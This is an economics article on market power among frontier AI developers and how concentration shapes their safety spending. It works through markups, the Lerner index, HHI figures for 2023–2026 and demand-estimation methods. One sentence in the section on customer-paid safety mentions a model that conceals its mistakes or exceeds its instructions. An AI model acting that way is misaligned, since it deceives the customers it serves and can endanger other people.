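# Market power among frontier AI developers and its effect on safety incentives

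## Basic terms for market power and AI safety

Frontier developers are the small group of companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. These models can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A developer has market power if it can profitably keep its price above the cost of supplying one more unit. Safety effort is the money, computing power and staff time a developer devotes to reducing the harm its models could do, along with any delay it accepts for that purpose.

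In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) considered market power and safety together. They found that the market for cutting-edge models tends strongly towards concentration among a few companies, and they listed the usual objections, including higher prices, restricted supply and growing influence over regulators. But they also said concentration might help with safety, since competition may push companies to release products sooner and do less safety research. How large either effect is remains an open question.

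### The developers and what they sell

Five of the frontier developers are American. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, makes Claude. Nearly all of both companies' business is selling models. Google, which makes Gemini, and Meta fund their model development largely from advertising. Meta joined the group recently. In October 2026 it launched models that it says can compete at the technological frontier, as Fried (2026) reported in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*. Meta sells them through an interface for software developers, according to its announcement, *Muse Wonder* (2026). The rocket company SpaceX owns xAI, which Elon Musk founded, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, and Anthropic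 raised $81.3 billion in its November IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

The Chinese developers Moonshot AI and DeepSeek instead publish the trained parameters of their models, so any company with enough chips can run these open-weight models and sell access to them. For example, Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on Anthropic's stock-market filing, reports that the American company Fireworks sells access to Moonshot's Kimi K3 from machines in the United States and keeps none of the customer's data. Counting American and Chinese companies together, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* found that eight developers offered the best quality at some price in April 2026, up from two about three years earlier.

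Businesses mostly buy access to AI models through an API, an interface that their own software sends requests to, and they pay by use. Usage is measured in tokens, short pieces of text that are often only part of a word. In autumn 2026 Anthropic charged $4 per million tokens sent to its Opus 5.5 model and $20 per million tokens the model generated. The smaller Sonnet 5.5 cost half as much. Individuals and offices tend to pay for a subscription instead, and Claude's plans for individuals ran from $20 to $200 a month. Sacra estimates that usage-based sales made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions 21%.

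OpenAI, by contrast, got about 60% of its revenue from consumer subscriptions in early 2026, according to Zhang (2026) in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The company began showing advertisements in ChatGPT that February, and by November its president was telling reporters that most of its revenue came from enterprise sales, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

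Developers also sell through the big cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude on their platforms. Google therefore sells Claude alongside its own Gemini, and it is also an investor in Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers of computing. Sales through partners make it harder to compare developers' sizes. For the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion and OpenAI about $10 billion, but Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, as Dina (2026) explains in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

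### Fixed cost, marginal cost and the Lerner index

To train a model, a developer runs thousands of chips for weeks or months and pays researchers for many unsuccessful experiments. Economists call this spending a fixed cost because it stays the same however much people use the model. It is also a sunk cost because a developer that leaves the market cannot get the money back.

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. For an AI model, it is the cost of the chip time and electricity used to write a reply, which comes to a tiny fraction of a cent per token. Adding customers therefore spreads the cost of training over more sales at little extra cost, which favours large sellers. In a later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra describe competition among the leading developers as fierce but still expect these economies of scale to leave the market with fewer of them.

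But marginal cost depends on whether a developer has spare chips. A developer with idle chips can answer one more request for little more than the price of the electricity. When its chips are busy, it has to rent more at short notice, which is expensive. Anthropic used $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Some of that capacity may have gone to training, so the figure is not a reliable measure of the cost of serving customers.

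To illustrate the measures of market power, suppose a developer sells its model's output for $10 per million tokens and spends $4 on computing to produce each additional million.

- The markup is price divided by marginal cost: 10 / 4 = 2.5.
- The Lerner index is the share of the price that lies above marginal cost: (10 − 4) / 10 = 0.6.

The markup and the Lerner index carry the same information, since the Lerner index equals 1 − 1/markup. If several rivals offer an identical model at the same cost, one can take all the customers by charging $9, then another by charging $8, and so on until the price is near the $4 cost. This outcome is called perfect competition, and it gives a markup of about 1 and a Lerner index of about 0. The index approaches 1 as the cost becomes negligible relative to the price.

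Open-weight models come closest to the competitive case because companies that didn't pay to train a model can compete to sell it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), a study of the market for model use, therefore assumes that an open-weight alternative sells at marginal cost. The owner of a closed model can then charge more only to the extent that its model is better or customers are slow to switch. In the study, a buyer that has built one version into its software reconsiders the choice only occasionally.

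The Lerner index fits API sales best. Subscriptions have no price per token to compare with the cost, because a subscriber pays nothing extra for another answer until the monthly allowance runs out.

### Why a high markup can go with a loss

Suppose the developer in the example spent $3 billion on training before it sold anything. Over the model's life, it sells 400 trillion tokens at $10 per million, which brings in $4 billion. Serving them costs $1.6 billion. That leaves $2.4 billion, which is $600 million less than the developer spent on training, even though the Lerner index was 0.6 throughout. The developer would have needed to sell 500 trillion tokens to break even.

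Economists write the condition as an inequality. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a model of automation by generative AI, a supplier trains a new model only if

(p − c) × U ≥ F

where p is the price per unit of use, c the marginal cost, U the use that the supplier expects over the model's lifetime (with later use counting for less) and F the cost of training. Competition works on the left side twice over. It pushes p towards c, and it shortens the time in which the model can collect its margin. In the example, a price cut to $7 would halve the margin and double the break-even volume to 1,000 trillion tokens.

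OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how short that time can be. It was the company's leading model for four months, from August to December 2025. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that over those months OpenAI took in about $6 billion from all its products and spent about $4 billion on the computing to run them. That left a gross profit of about $2 billion and a gross margin, the share of revenue left after such direct costs, of about 30% after rounding. But OpenAI had spent roughly $5 billion on research and development in just the four months before the launch. The paper stresses that there is no clean way to assign research spending to one model, and a longer or shorter window would change the answer.

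OpenAI's accounts for the whole of 2025 follow the same pattern. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports revenue of $13.07 billion, direct costs of $7.5 billion, and research and development spending of $19.18 billion, based on the company's audited statements. For every dollar of revenue, OpenAI kept about 43 cents after direct costs and spent $1.47 on research and development. Its operating loss was $20.92 billion.

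A gross margin is only a rough stand-in for the Lerner index because it averages over all use instead of measuring the margin on one more unit. OpenAI's gross margin also includes the computing for free ChatGPT users, which Sevilla and colleagues put at 40 to 50% of the computing the company uses to run models. Its margin on paid tokens is therefore probably higher than its accounts suggest.

Such losses may also be an investment. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, have argued that each model earns back its own cost and that the company loses money only because it is already paying for a bigger successor. The estimate above suggests that GPT-5 did not earn back its cost. Anthropic, however, made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. It then lost $567 million in the third, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped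 in the third quarter*. Expensive short-term computing and a $2 billion non-cash charge for donations contributed to the loss, and price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million.

The relevant sum for safety is often economic rent, the profit above what is needed to keep a company in the market. A developer with a Lerner index of 0.6 and a large loss has market power but currently no rent. It can still pay for safety work, but with money from investors who expect future rents.

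### Safety that customers pay for and protection of outsiders

"Safety" covers two goods that reach different people, one of which reaches customers. A bank that offers a model to its clients wants correct answers, private records and no bad press about what the model says. It will pay more to a supplier that offers these things, or refuse one that does not. Zhang writes that Anthropic has won more durable contracts in finance and law by promising that its coding tool leaves customer data alone. The OECD expects concerns about security, safety and operational failures to increasingly hinder adoption, which gives sellers a commercial reason to address them.

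Other safety work protects people who have no contract with the developer. It protects hospitals from attackers who use a model to break into their computers, populations from pathogens that a model helped to make, and nearly everyone from a developer losing control of a very capable system. No buyer asks for this protection on their behalf, and in the first two cases the dangerous user is a paying customer who would prefer less of it.

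Protecting outsiders can therefore directly reduce sales. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or its commercial terms accounted for 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is about $1.7 to $2.3 billion. Many of these breaches may have endangered nobody, since the estimate includes violations of commercial terms, but strict enforcement gives up roughly that much revenue.

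Markets provide the safety that customers want better than they protect outsiders, because prices reflect only what buyers will pay. When a developer moves fast and creates a risk, it bears part of that risk through lost sales and lawsuits. The hazard externality is the part that falls on others, which the developer has no commercial reason to count. In another invented example, a safety test costs $50 million and prevents expected losses of $20 million to the developer, $60 million to its rivals and $200 million to the public. The rivals would lose money because an accident would turn the public against AI in general. A developer with rivals would skip the test, since it would spend $50 million to avoid losing $20 million. A company that owned the whole industry would run it, since it would avoid losing $80 million. If the test cost $100 million, even the monopolist would skip it, although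 running it would leave society $180 million better off. Concentration therefore gives a developer a reason to count losses across the industry, but not losses to the public.

The law and developers' own motives narrow the gap somewhat. Courts can make a developer pay for harm to strangers, but only up to what its assets and insurance cover. According to Sacra, Anthropic has warned investors that catastrophic liabilities could exceed its coverage. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This duty does not specify how much weight each must get. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) examined the first version of the filing and thought the company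 was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety, presumably because it was addressing investors.

The two goods overlap. A model that conceals its mistakes or exceeds its instructions is a nuisance to the customer and may endanger others, and the same research may fix both problems. Customers also buy less safety than they want because they can rarely check a supplier's promises before something goes wrong.

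### Two questions about concentration

Having fewer and more profitable developers could affect safety in two ways. It could change how much each developer spends on safety when it decides alone, and it could make it easier for developers to agree on a common rule, such as a limit on speed or a required level of testing. These effects could differ, since two evenly matched companies might each spend too little on testing and yet find it easy to agree on a rule. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will accept outside evaluators in its offices whatever other developers do, but will slow down the most advanced work only if the whole industry does.

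Several forces bear on the answers, and most of them cut both ways.

- When commercial leadership tends to go to whoever arrives first, a developer with rivals close behind has reason to trade testing for time.
- Each additional developer leaves every one of them with a smaller share of the losses from a disaster, and so with more risk that it ignores.
- Rent pays for safety effort, and the prospect of it makes the race more worth winning.
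- A developer that expects large profits for years has more to lose from an accident, unless its customers have nowhere else to go.
- Waiting to release a model allows more testing and a chance to learn from other companies' mistakes, but it uses up a lead that may last only months.
- A few companies can negotiate with and watch one another more easily than many can, and they can use the same contacts to fix prices.
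- Large developers give a regulator fewer companies to supervise and more lobbying to withstand.
- Open-weight models hold down everybody else's markups, and they also put capable systems into the hands of people whom no developer supervises.

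## How concentrated the market is

A market is concentrated when a few sellers account for most of its sales. Measures of concentration depend on which products are counted together, and for AI models that choice greatly changes the result. The research firm Emarketer forecasts that only 5.4% of American internet users will use Claude in 2026, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. But Anthropic takes 55% of what businesses spend on API access, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the venture capital firm's latest yearly report on enterprise AI. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.

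### Which products form one market

Competition authorities usually define a market with the hypothetical-monopolist test. They take a narrow group of products, imagine that one company controls all of them, and ask whether it could profitably impose a small, lasting price increase, usually 5%. If too many buyers would switch to products outside the group, the group is too narrow, so the authorities add the closest substitute and repeat the test.

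Suppose that one company sold every product in the group at the $10 price and $4 computing cost of the earlier example. A 5% rise lifts the price to $10.50 and the margin from $6 to $6.50. Profit stays the same if the company keeps 6 / 6.50 = 92.3% of its sales, so the rise pays as long as it loses less than 7.7% of them. In general the break-even loss is

t / (t + m)

where t is the price rise as a fraction and m is the Lerner index. With a Lerner index of 0.2 instead of 0.6, the company could lose up to 20% of its sales.

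Authorities can't use a 5% price increase to define the market for a free chatbot, but the US merger guidelines let them consider a worsening of other terms instead, such as lower quality.

The test would probably divide AI models into several markets. Consumer chatbots look like one, because someone who talks to ChatGPT on a phone can't replace it with an API, which needs a programmer. APIs look like another, because a business that has built a model into its own software can't use a chat subscription instead. Coding tools, which edit files and run tests, may be a third. The boundaries of that market are unclear because the makers of independent tools buy models from the same developers whose coding agents they compete with.

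The market could also be defined more broadly to include office software with AI features. Okta, whose software signs employees in to their applications, found that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business accounts in March 2026 but still had less than half the account volume of Microsoft 365, an office suite with such features. Whether an assistant inside a spreadsheet competes with Claude depends on the task.

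It is harder to say whether the most capable models form a market of their own. Prices in a single market tend to move together, but *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the prices of cheap and expensive models did not. The price of economy models halved about every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models about every 1.5 years, while flagship prices showed almost no trend. But Du defines flagships as models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model leaves the group when its price drops to $5 or less, which would hide a fall in flagship prices.

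For ordinary work, the best models seem to compete with cheaper ones, judging by buyers' behaviour in 2026. Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for businesses, has heard from companies that now set cheaper models as the default because they perform well enough. The share of tokens going to frontier models fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% a few weeks later, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Buyers with tasks that only the best model can do have no cheaper alternative, and a seller that could identify them could charge them more.

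### The HHI and the four-firm share

The four-firm share is the combined share of the four largest sellers. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all sellers' percentage shares, so large sellers count for more. For example, a market in which four sellers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% has a four-firm share of 100% and an HHI of 3,000.

- The four-firm share is 40 + 30 + 20 + 10 = 100%.
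- The HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

A market whose four sellers hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% has an HHI, the sum of the squared percentage shares, of 3,000. If each seller had 25%, the HHI would fall to 2,500, but the four-firm share would still be 100%. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same index, which is 3.3 for the first market and 4 for the second. If the two smallest sellers in the first market merged, their combined 30% share would add 900 points instead of 500, and the HHI would rise to 3,400.

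US agencies use these numbers to screen mergers. Under their 2023 guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points to the HHI and either the market is highly concentrated or the merger gives one company more than 30% of it. According to the law firm Linklaters' *Out Over Their Skis?*, the previous guidelines set the threshold for high concentration at 2,500. Some lawyers expected the Trump administration to withdraw the 2023 guidelines, according to WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025), but in February 2025 the FTC, one of the two agencies, announced that they remain in effect.

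### Measured concentration, 2023 to 2026

Du estimated that the HHI for paid model use fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 3,215 a year later and 2,086 in early 2026. The four-firm share fell from about 95% to 81%. OpenAI's 65% share accounted for 4,225 points of the 2023 figure. By 2026 its share had fallen to 34%, and DeepSeek had grown from nothing to 13% within 18 months.

Du concluded that the market had become moderately concentrated and was correcting itself, so antitrust action was less urgent. That classification uses the old threshold of 2,500. Under the current guidelines, Du's figure of 2,086 still counts as highly concentrated. The estimates are also uncertain, because Du had no sales volumes and inferred the shares from proxies without explaining how in the paper's data section.

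Because data on market share are scarce, the OECD counted developers on what it calls the AI economic frontier, which consists of the model with the lowest price per token at each level of quality, as measured by common benchmarks. The number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight over three years, and a place on it lasts only a few months. The OECD also found 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. These counts give a company with a cheap small model the same weight as one with the best model in the world, so one or two companies could still be taking most of the money.

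Concentration measured by spending has recently risen. Menlo estimated Anthropic's share of business spending on APIs at 55% in 2026, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%. The HHI from these three sellers alone rose from 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770 to 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067. The remaining 5% of spending could add at most 25 points to the 2026 total.

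The fall in Du's series and the rise in Menlo's don't directly contradict each other, since Du's series stops in early 2026. But Du puts DeepSeek's share alone at 13%, while Menlo gives all open-weight models 4% of spending and 19% of usage. Du's proxies probably track usage more closely than spending.

Menlo's ranking also depends on which customers are surveyed. Another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed chief information officers some months earlier. Its report, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI's share of their spending on models at about 56%. The firm says the gains it reports for Anthropic exclude AI coding start-ups, some of which are among Anthropic's biggest customers, so the gap between the surveys need not come from bias. Both surveys imply a highly concentrated market, and a 56% share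 alone adds 3,136 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

Menlo estimates that businesses spent $34 billion on coding tools in 2026, of which $24 billion (71%) went to the AI labs' own coding agents, up from less than a quarter a year earlier. The two main sellers are Anthropic, with Claude Code, and OpenAI, with Codex. The 71% also includes Google's coding agent, so it is an upper limit on the two leaders' direct share. Anthropic and OpenAI also earn money from independent tools that run on their models.

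### How the answer changes with what is counted

The table compares Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on three measures, with each row rescaled so that the three companies' shares add up to 100%. The spending figures come from Menlo, the consumer figures from Emarketer's forecast, and the count of paying businesses from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). A business that pays two sellers counts once for each.

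| What is counted | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | HHI among the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on APIs, 2026 | 57.9% | 32.6% | 9.5% | 4,500 |
| US businesses that pay the seller, January 2026 | 32.6% | 59.9% | 7.5% | 4,700 |
| US internet users who use the chatbot, 2026 forecast | 7.8% | 52.7% | 39.5% | 4,400 |

The HHI varies little between rows, partly because it can't fall below 3,333 with three sellers, but Anthropic's share ranges from 8% to 58%. A regulator assessing a merger would care about the HHI, while someone asking which company could slow the industry by itself would need to know which market leads to the next model.

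Part of the difference in the second row comes from the date. By August 2026, 43.8% of businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 39.8% paid OpenAI. These percentages overlap, so squaring them would not give an HHI. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports that almost 56% of Ramp's customers paid for at least one AI service in July, so more than a quarter must have paid both companies. It also notes that Ramp's sample of over 70,000 businesses has many technology firms and misses large corporations that manage their expenses elsewhere. Google's figure is probably low, because Google can include Gemini in office software that businesses already buy.

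The market looks less concentrated when measured by tokens than by spending, because open-weight models are much cheaper. If the closed developers split their 81% of tokens in the same proportions as their revenue, the three leaders would contribute about 2,900 to the HHI, instead of 4,070 by spending. The actual proportions differ. Sacra reports that on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens in one week of August 2026, while Anthropic's more expensive Opus 5 ranked ninth.

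OpenAI and Anthropic receive 89% of the revenue of AI start-ups, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. This share leaves out important sellers such as Google and Meta, which are not start-ups.

For compute, measured concentration depends on whether chips are counted by owner or by user. Google runs Gemini on its own chips and data centres. It also supplies Anthropic, whose prospectus discloses a hosting commitment with Google of at least $121.3 billion, according to Sacra. Counting by owner would credit Google with machines that run Claude. The chip market is more concentrated than the model market. The OECD puts Nvidia's share of 2023 sales of graphics processors, the chips most developers use, at 90%, which means an HHI of at least 8,100.

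### Large customers and their bargaining power

The top 1% of business customers supply 80% of enterprise revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Ramp data in PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*. If that group cut its spending by 10%, each company would lose 8% of its enterprise revenue. A drop of nearly that size happened in August 2026, when AI spending per employee at the heaviest-spending 1% of businesses fell by 9.7% to $7,205 a month, though Ramp thinks summer holidays may explain some of the drop.

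Anthropic has become less dependent on individual customers. In 2025, two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue. PYMNTS identifies them as the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer supplied more than 10%, according to Sacra, but the five largest together still supplied about 25%.

A large buyer can push for a discount, divide its orders or leave. Few seem to have given up these options by contract. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic's customers had contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than the company took in during the third quarter alone. When Anthropic launched a legal product, the contract-review company Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI. Some buyers can also meet part of their needs without a closed developer. Cursor, for instance, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's open-weight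 Kimi K2.5.

These options limit how far a developer can raise prices for its biggest customers, even if it has 55% of the market. Developers also have some leverage, because they now sell coding agents directly to programmers and depend less on toolmakers to reach them. Smaller customers have less bargaining power and probably pay closer to the list price.

Large customers could demand the kinds of safety that benefit them. But a developer that gets a quarter of its revenue from five accounts may hesitate to suspend one of them for misuse, or to withdraw a model they depend on.

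### Concentration, markups and changes of leader

The classic argument for linking the HHI to market power comes from a model by the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, in which each seller decides how much to supply and the price adjusts until buyers take all of it. The average Lerner index, weighted by sales, is then

L = H / e

where H is the HHI divided by 10,000 and e is the percentage by which the whole market's sales fall when all prices rise by 1%. On Menlo's figures H is about 0.41. The Lerner index would be 0.41 if e were 1, but only 0.14 if e were 3, so the same concentration could go with very different markups.

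If sellers instead set prices for nearly identical products, two of them are enough to push the price down to marginal cost. With two sellers, the HHI would be at least 5,000, but the Lerner index would be about 0. Cournot's model fits better when chips are scarce, since a developer gains little by undercutting a rival whose customers it can't serve. The real market probably lies between these models, and estimates of how readily customers switch between sellers are a more direct way to find out where.

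The HHI can also rise because the leader has made a better product, which is a sign of competition. Menlo's figures imply that the HHI rose by almost half in a year, while the average price that businesses in Ramp's data paid per million tokens fell by 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. Price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, as did the move to cheaper models. This doesn't prove that markups fell, because the cost of running models may have fallen too.

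A low HHI wouldn't show that developers had stopped racing. Ten equal developers would have an HHI of only 1,000, but each would have nine rivals that might overtake it. Sales also reflect models already on the market, not the next ones developers are racing to build. In Menlo's data, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the open-weight models account for 99% of spending, which leaves about 1% for all other closed models, including xAI's. A developer with 1% of sales can still make the others hurry if its next model could be the best.

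Market shares have changed too fast for any single year to be representative. OpenAI had 50% of business API spending in 2023 and Anthropic had 12%, according to earlier Menlo figures cited by PYMNTS. Averaged over 2023, 2025 and 2026, each has about 36%, although one of them led by a wide margin in most of those years. The HHI stays the same when two companies swap shares, since a 60/40 split gives 5,200 whichever company has the 60.

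Spending by new customers can shift even faster. In early December 2025, OpenAI received 60% of what first-time business buyers of AI spent on OpenAI and Anthropic, but by mid-March 2026 Anthropic received over 73%, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026). Short-run trends are also unreliable. In August 2026, Kitson reported that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic and regaining market share, but Ramp's figures for that month showed Anthropic extending its lead.

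Customers can switch quickly because most businesses already use several suppliers. Okta found that a majority of its enterprise customers used more than one AI platform in June 2026. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, writes in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* that the cost of switching between OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding models is minimal.

With such customers, a developer can lose its position within months, so a 55% share gives it less security than the same share would give a railway or a telephone company. If two companies alternated as monopolist every six months, the HHI would be 10,000 on any given day, but over a year each would have half the sales, and each would spend its time as monopolist preparing for the next change.

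Models turn over more than companies do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's combined share of business API spending rose from 88% in 2025 to 95% in 2026, even though Google's own share fell by more than half. The OECD warns that scarce chips, data and skilled staff, along with partnerships between model developers and cloud companies, could turn temporary leads into lasting ones.

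## Estimating markups from customer demand

Economists can estimate a developer's markup, the gap between its price and its marginal cost, from how customers react to price changes. They can't do this from market shares. The less customers react to a price increase, the further above marginal cost the developer will set its price. This method doesn't require data on the developer's costs, but it assumes that the developer charges the price that maximizes its profit.

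### The inverse-elasticity rule

A product's own-price elasticity, E, is the percentage by which its sales fall when its price rises by 1%. Suppose a developer sells q units at a price p, and each costs c to supply. If it raises the price slightly, it earns a little more on every unit it still sells, but it loses the margin p − c on every unit that customers stop buying. At the most profitable price, the gain and the loss from a $1 increase balance:

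q = (p − c) × (units lost per dollar of increase)

By the definition of elasticity, the units lost per dollar are E × q / p. Substituting this and cancelling q gives

(p − c) / p = 1 / E

The left side is the Lerner index. In the earlier example, the price is $10, the cost is $4 and the Lerner index is 0.6, so the price maximizes profit only if the elasticity is 1 / 0.6 = 1.67.

The rule has no solution when E is below 1. A developer could then raise its price by 1%, lose less than 1% of its sales, and have more revenue and lower costs, so it should keep raising the price until customers become more sensitive to it. When E is just above 1, a small error in estimating it causes a large error in the markup. The markup p / c equals E / (E − 1), which is 2 for an elasticity of 2, 6 for 1.2 and 11 for 1.1.

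### Shares and margins in a logit model

To estimate elasticities for many competing products at once, economists usually start with the logit model, in which each customer picks the option that gives the highest utility. Customer i's utility from model j is

u_ij = βx_j − αp_j + ξ_j + e_ij

Here x_j is quality that the economist can measure, such as a benchmark score, and α is the weight that customers put on a dollar of price. The term ξ_j is quality that customers notice but that is missing from the data, such as reliability, and e_ij is customer i's taste for model j. Customers can also choose an outside option, buying none of the models in the data.

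Write δ_j for the part of utility that all customers share, βx_j − αp_j + ξ_j, and set it to zero for the outside option. If personal tastes follow what statisticians call a type-1 extreme value distribution, model j's market share is

s_j = exp(δ_j) / (1 + sum of exp(δ_k) over all models k)

The markup follows in three steps.

1. A $1 price increase lowers the model's share by α × s_j × (1 − s_j).
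2. Multiplying by p_j / s_j turns this into the elasticity, E_j = αp_j(1 − s_j).
3. Putting E_j into the inverse-elasticity rule gives p_j − c_j = 1 / (α(1 − s_j)).

The margin in dollars is therefore larger for a developer with a larger share and smaller when customers care more about price. Economists can estimate α with an ordinary linear regression because the logarithm of the ratio of s_j to the outside option's share equals βx_j − αp_j + ξ_j, which is linear in x_j and p_j.

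For example, suppose that in the data, among otherwise identical models, one that costs $2 more sells 39% less. Then exp(−2α) = 0.61 and α = 0.25. A developer that charges $10 and has a third of the market would have a margin of 1 / (0.25 × 2/3) = $6. Its marginal cost would be $4 and its elasticity 1.67, as before. If it also owned a second model with a sixth of the market, the economist would use its combined share of one half. The implied margin would rise to $8 and the implied cost would fall to $2, because some customers who left one model over its price would switch to the other.

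The same arithmetic applies to safety measures that cost money on every use. Suppose the developer with one model starts running a second system over each reply to catch dangerous ones, at 10 cents per million tokens. If rivals don't change their prices, the developer would raise its price by about 7 cents, lose about 0.4 percentage points of market share and earn 1.7% less profit. If competition had held its margin to $1 instead of $6, the same measure would cut its profit by about 10%. A rule requiring every developer to run such a system would cost each of them less, because rivals' prices would rise too.

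### Unseen quality and instruments

The regression understates how sensitive customers are to price because developers know more about their models than economists do. A developer with an unusually reliable model can charge more for it and still sell more of it, so high prices appear alongside high sales in the data.

In the example, suppose the model that costs $2 more is also more reliable, so it sells only 10% less. An economist without data on reliability would estimate α at 0.053 and the margin at $28. At a price of $10, that margin implies a marginal cost of about −$18, which is impossible.

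An instrument is a variable that affects sales only by moving the price. The rental price of chips may be one, since customers don't care what the developer pays for chips. Another common choice is the number and quality of rival products, which limits what a developer can charge without changing how good its own model is. The economist predicts each price from the instruments, then measures how sales respond to the predicted prices, which unseen quality has not influenced.

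Good instruments are hard to find for language models because developers set a price at launch and seldom change it. In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, an honours thesis at New York University, Lisk (2026) calculated that price changes over time within individual models made up only 0.02% of the price variation in the data.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, which uses data from the same marketplace, tried DeepSeek's release of very cheap models in January 2025 as an instrument for price. Incumbents' list prices barely moved in response, and the same calculation for 25 other eight-week periods gave similar results, so the instrument only captured the ordinary difference between expensive and cheap models. The study also tried the cost of hosting models of a similar size, which predicted which models were expensive but not when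 a model's price changed.

### What random coefficients add

Plain logit has two other weaknesses. First, it implies that customers who leave a model spread over the other options in proportion to market share, so a company that drops a coding model would be as likely to pick a popular role-play model as an equally popular coding model. Second, it implies that two models with the same share have the same dollar margin, even if one sells for $45 per million tokens and the other for 10 cents. Economists can fix the second problem by using the logarithm of price, as both OpenRouter studies just described do, so that the Lerner index, rather than the dollar margin, depends on the share.

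Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes dealt with both problems in a 1995 study of car prices. In their random-coefficients model, each customer has a personal sensitivity to price, α_i, and personal weights on the product's features. The elasticity becomes

E_j = (p_j / s_j) × average over customers of α_i s_ij (1 − s_ij)

where s_ij is the probability that customer i chooses product j. People who buy an expensive model tend to have a low α_i, so the model can keep a high margin. When its price rises, they tend to move to other models with similar features.

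To estimate the model, the economist guesses how widely tastes vary, simulates many customers and finds the δ_j that reproduce the observed market shares. This gives a value of ξ_j for every product. The economist then revises the guess until the correlation between these values and the instruments is as close to zero as possible.

The estimated markup can depend greatly on the choice of model. *Penalized GMM Framework for Inference on Functionals of Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Estimators* (2026) estimated an average elasticity of 3.1 with plain logit and 8.9 with random coefficients from the same soft-drink data. For a seller of one product, these imply Lerner indices of 0.32 and 0.11. The higher elasticity isn't necessarily right, since it is well above earlier estimates for soft drinks and the data had no cost instruments. But in simulations, where the true answer is known, *Scalable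 Nonparametric Demand Estimation in Differentiated Product Markets* (2026) found that plain logit did substantially worse than random coefficients, especially at predicting where departing customers go.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have estimated markups for language models from a structural demand model, whether plain logit or random coefficients. The closest work either estimates elasticities without deriving markups or infers elasticities from a known margin.

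### Elasticity estimates for language models

Nearly all the evidence comes from OpenRouter. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. Models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7% more, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. It concluded that demand is relatively inelastic and that closed developers have pricing power in critical applications.

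Developers may well have pricing power, but comparing price and use across models can't establish it, because that doesn't separate price from quality. In one dataset, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 38 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B Instruct, a small open-weight model, and had about 9,000 times the use. Raising Qwen's price would hardly attract customers, so the gap in use probably reflects quality.

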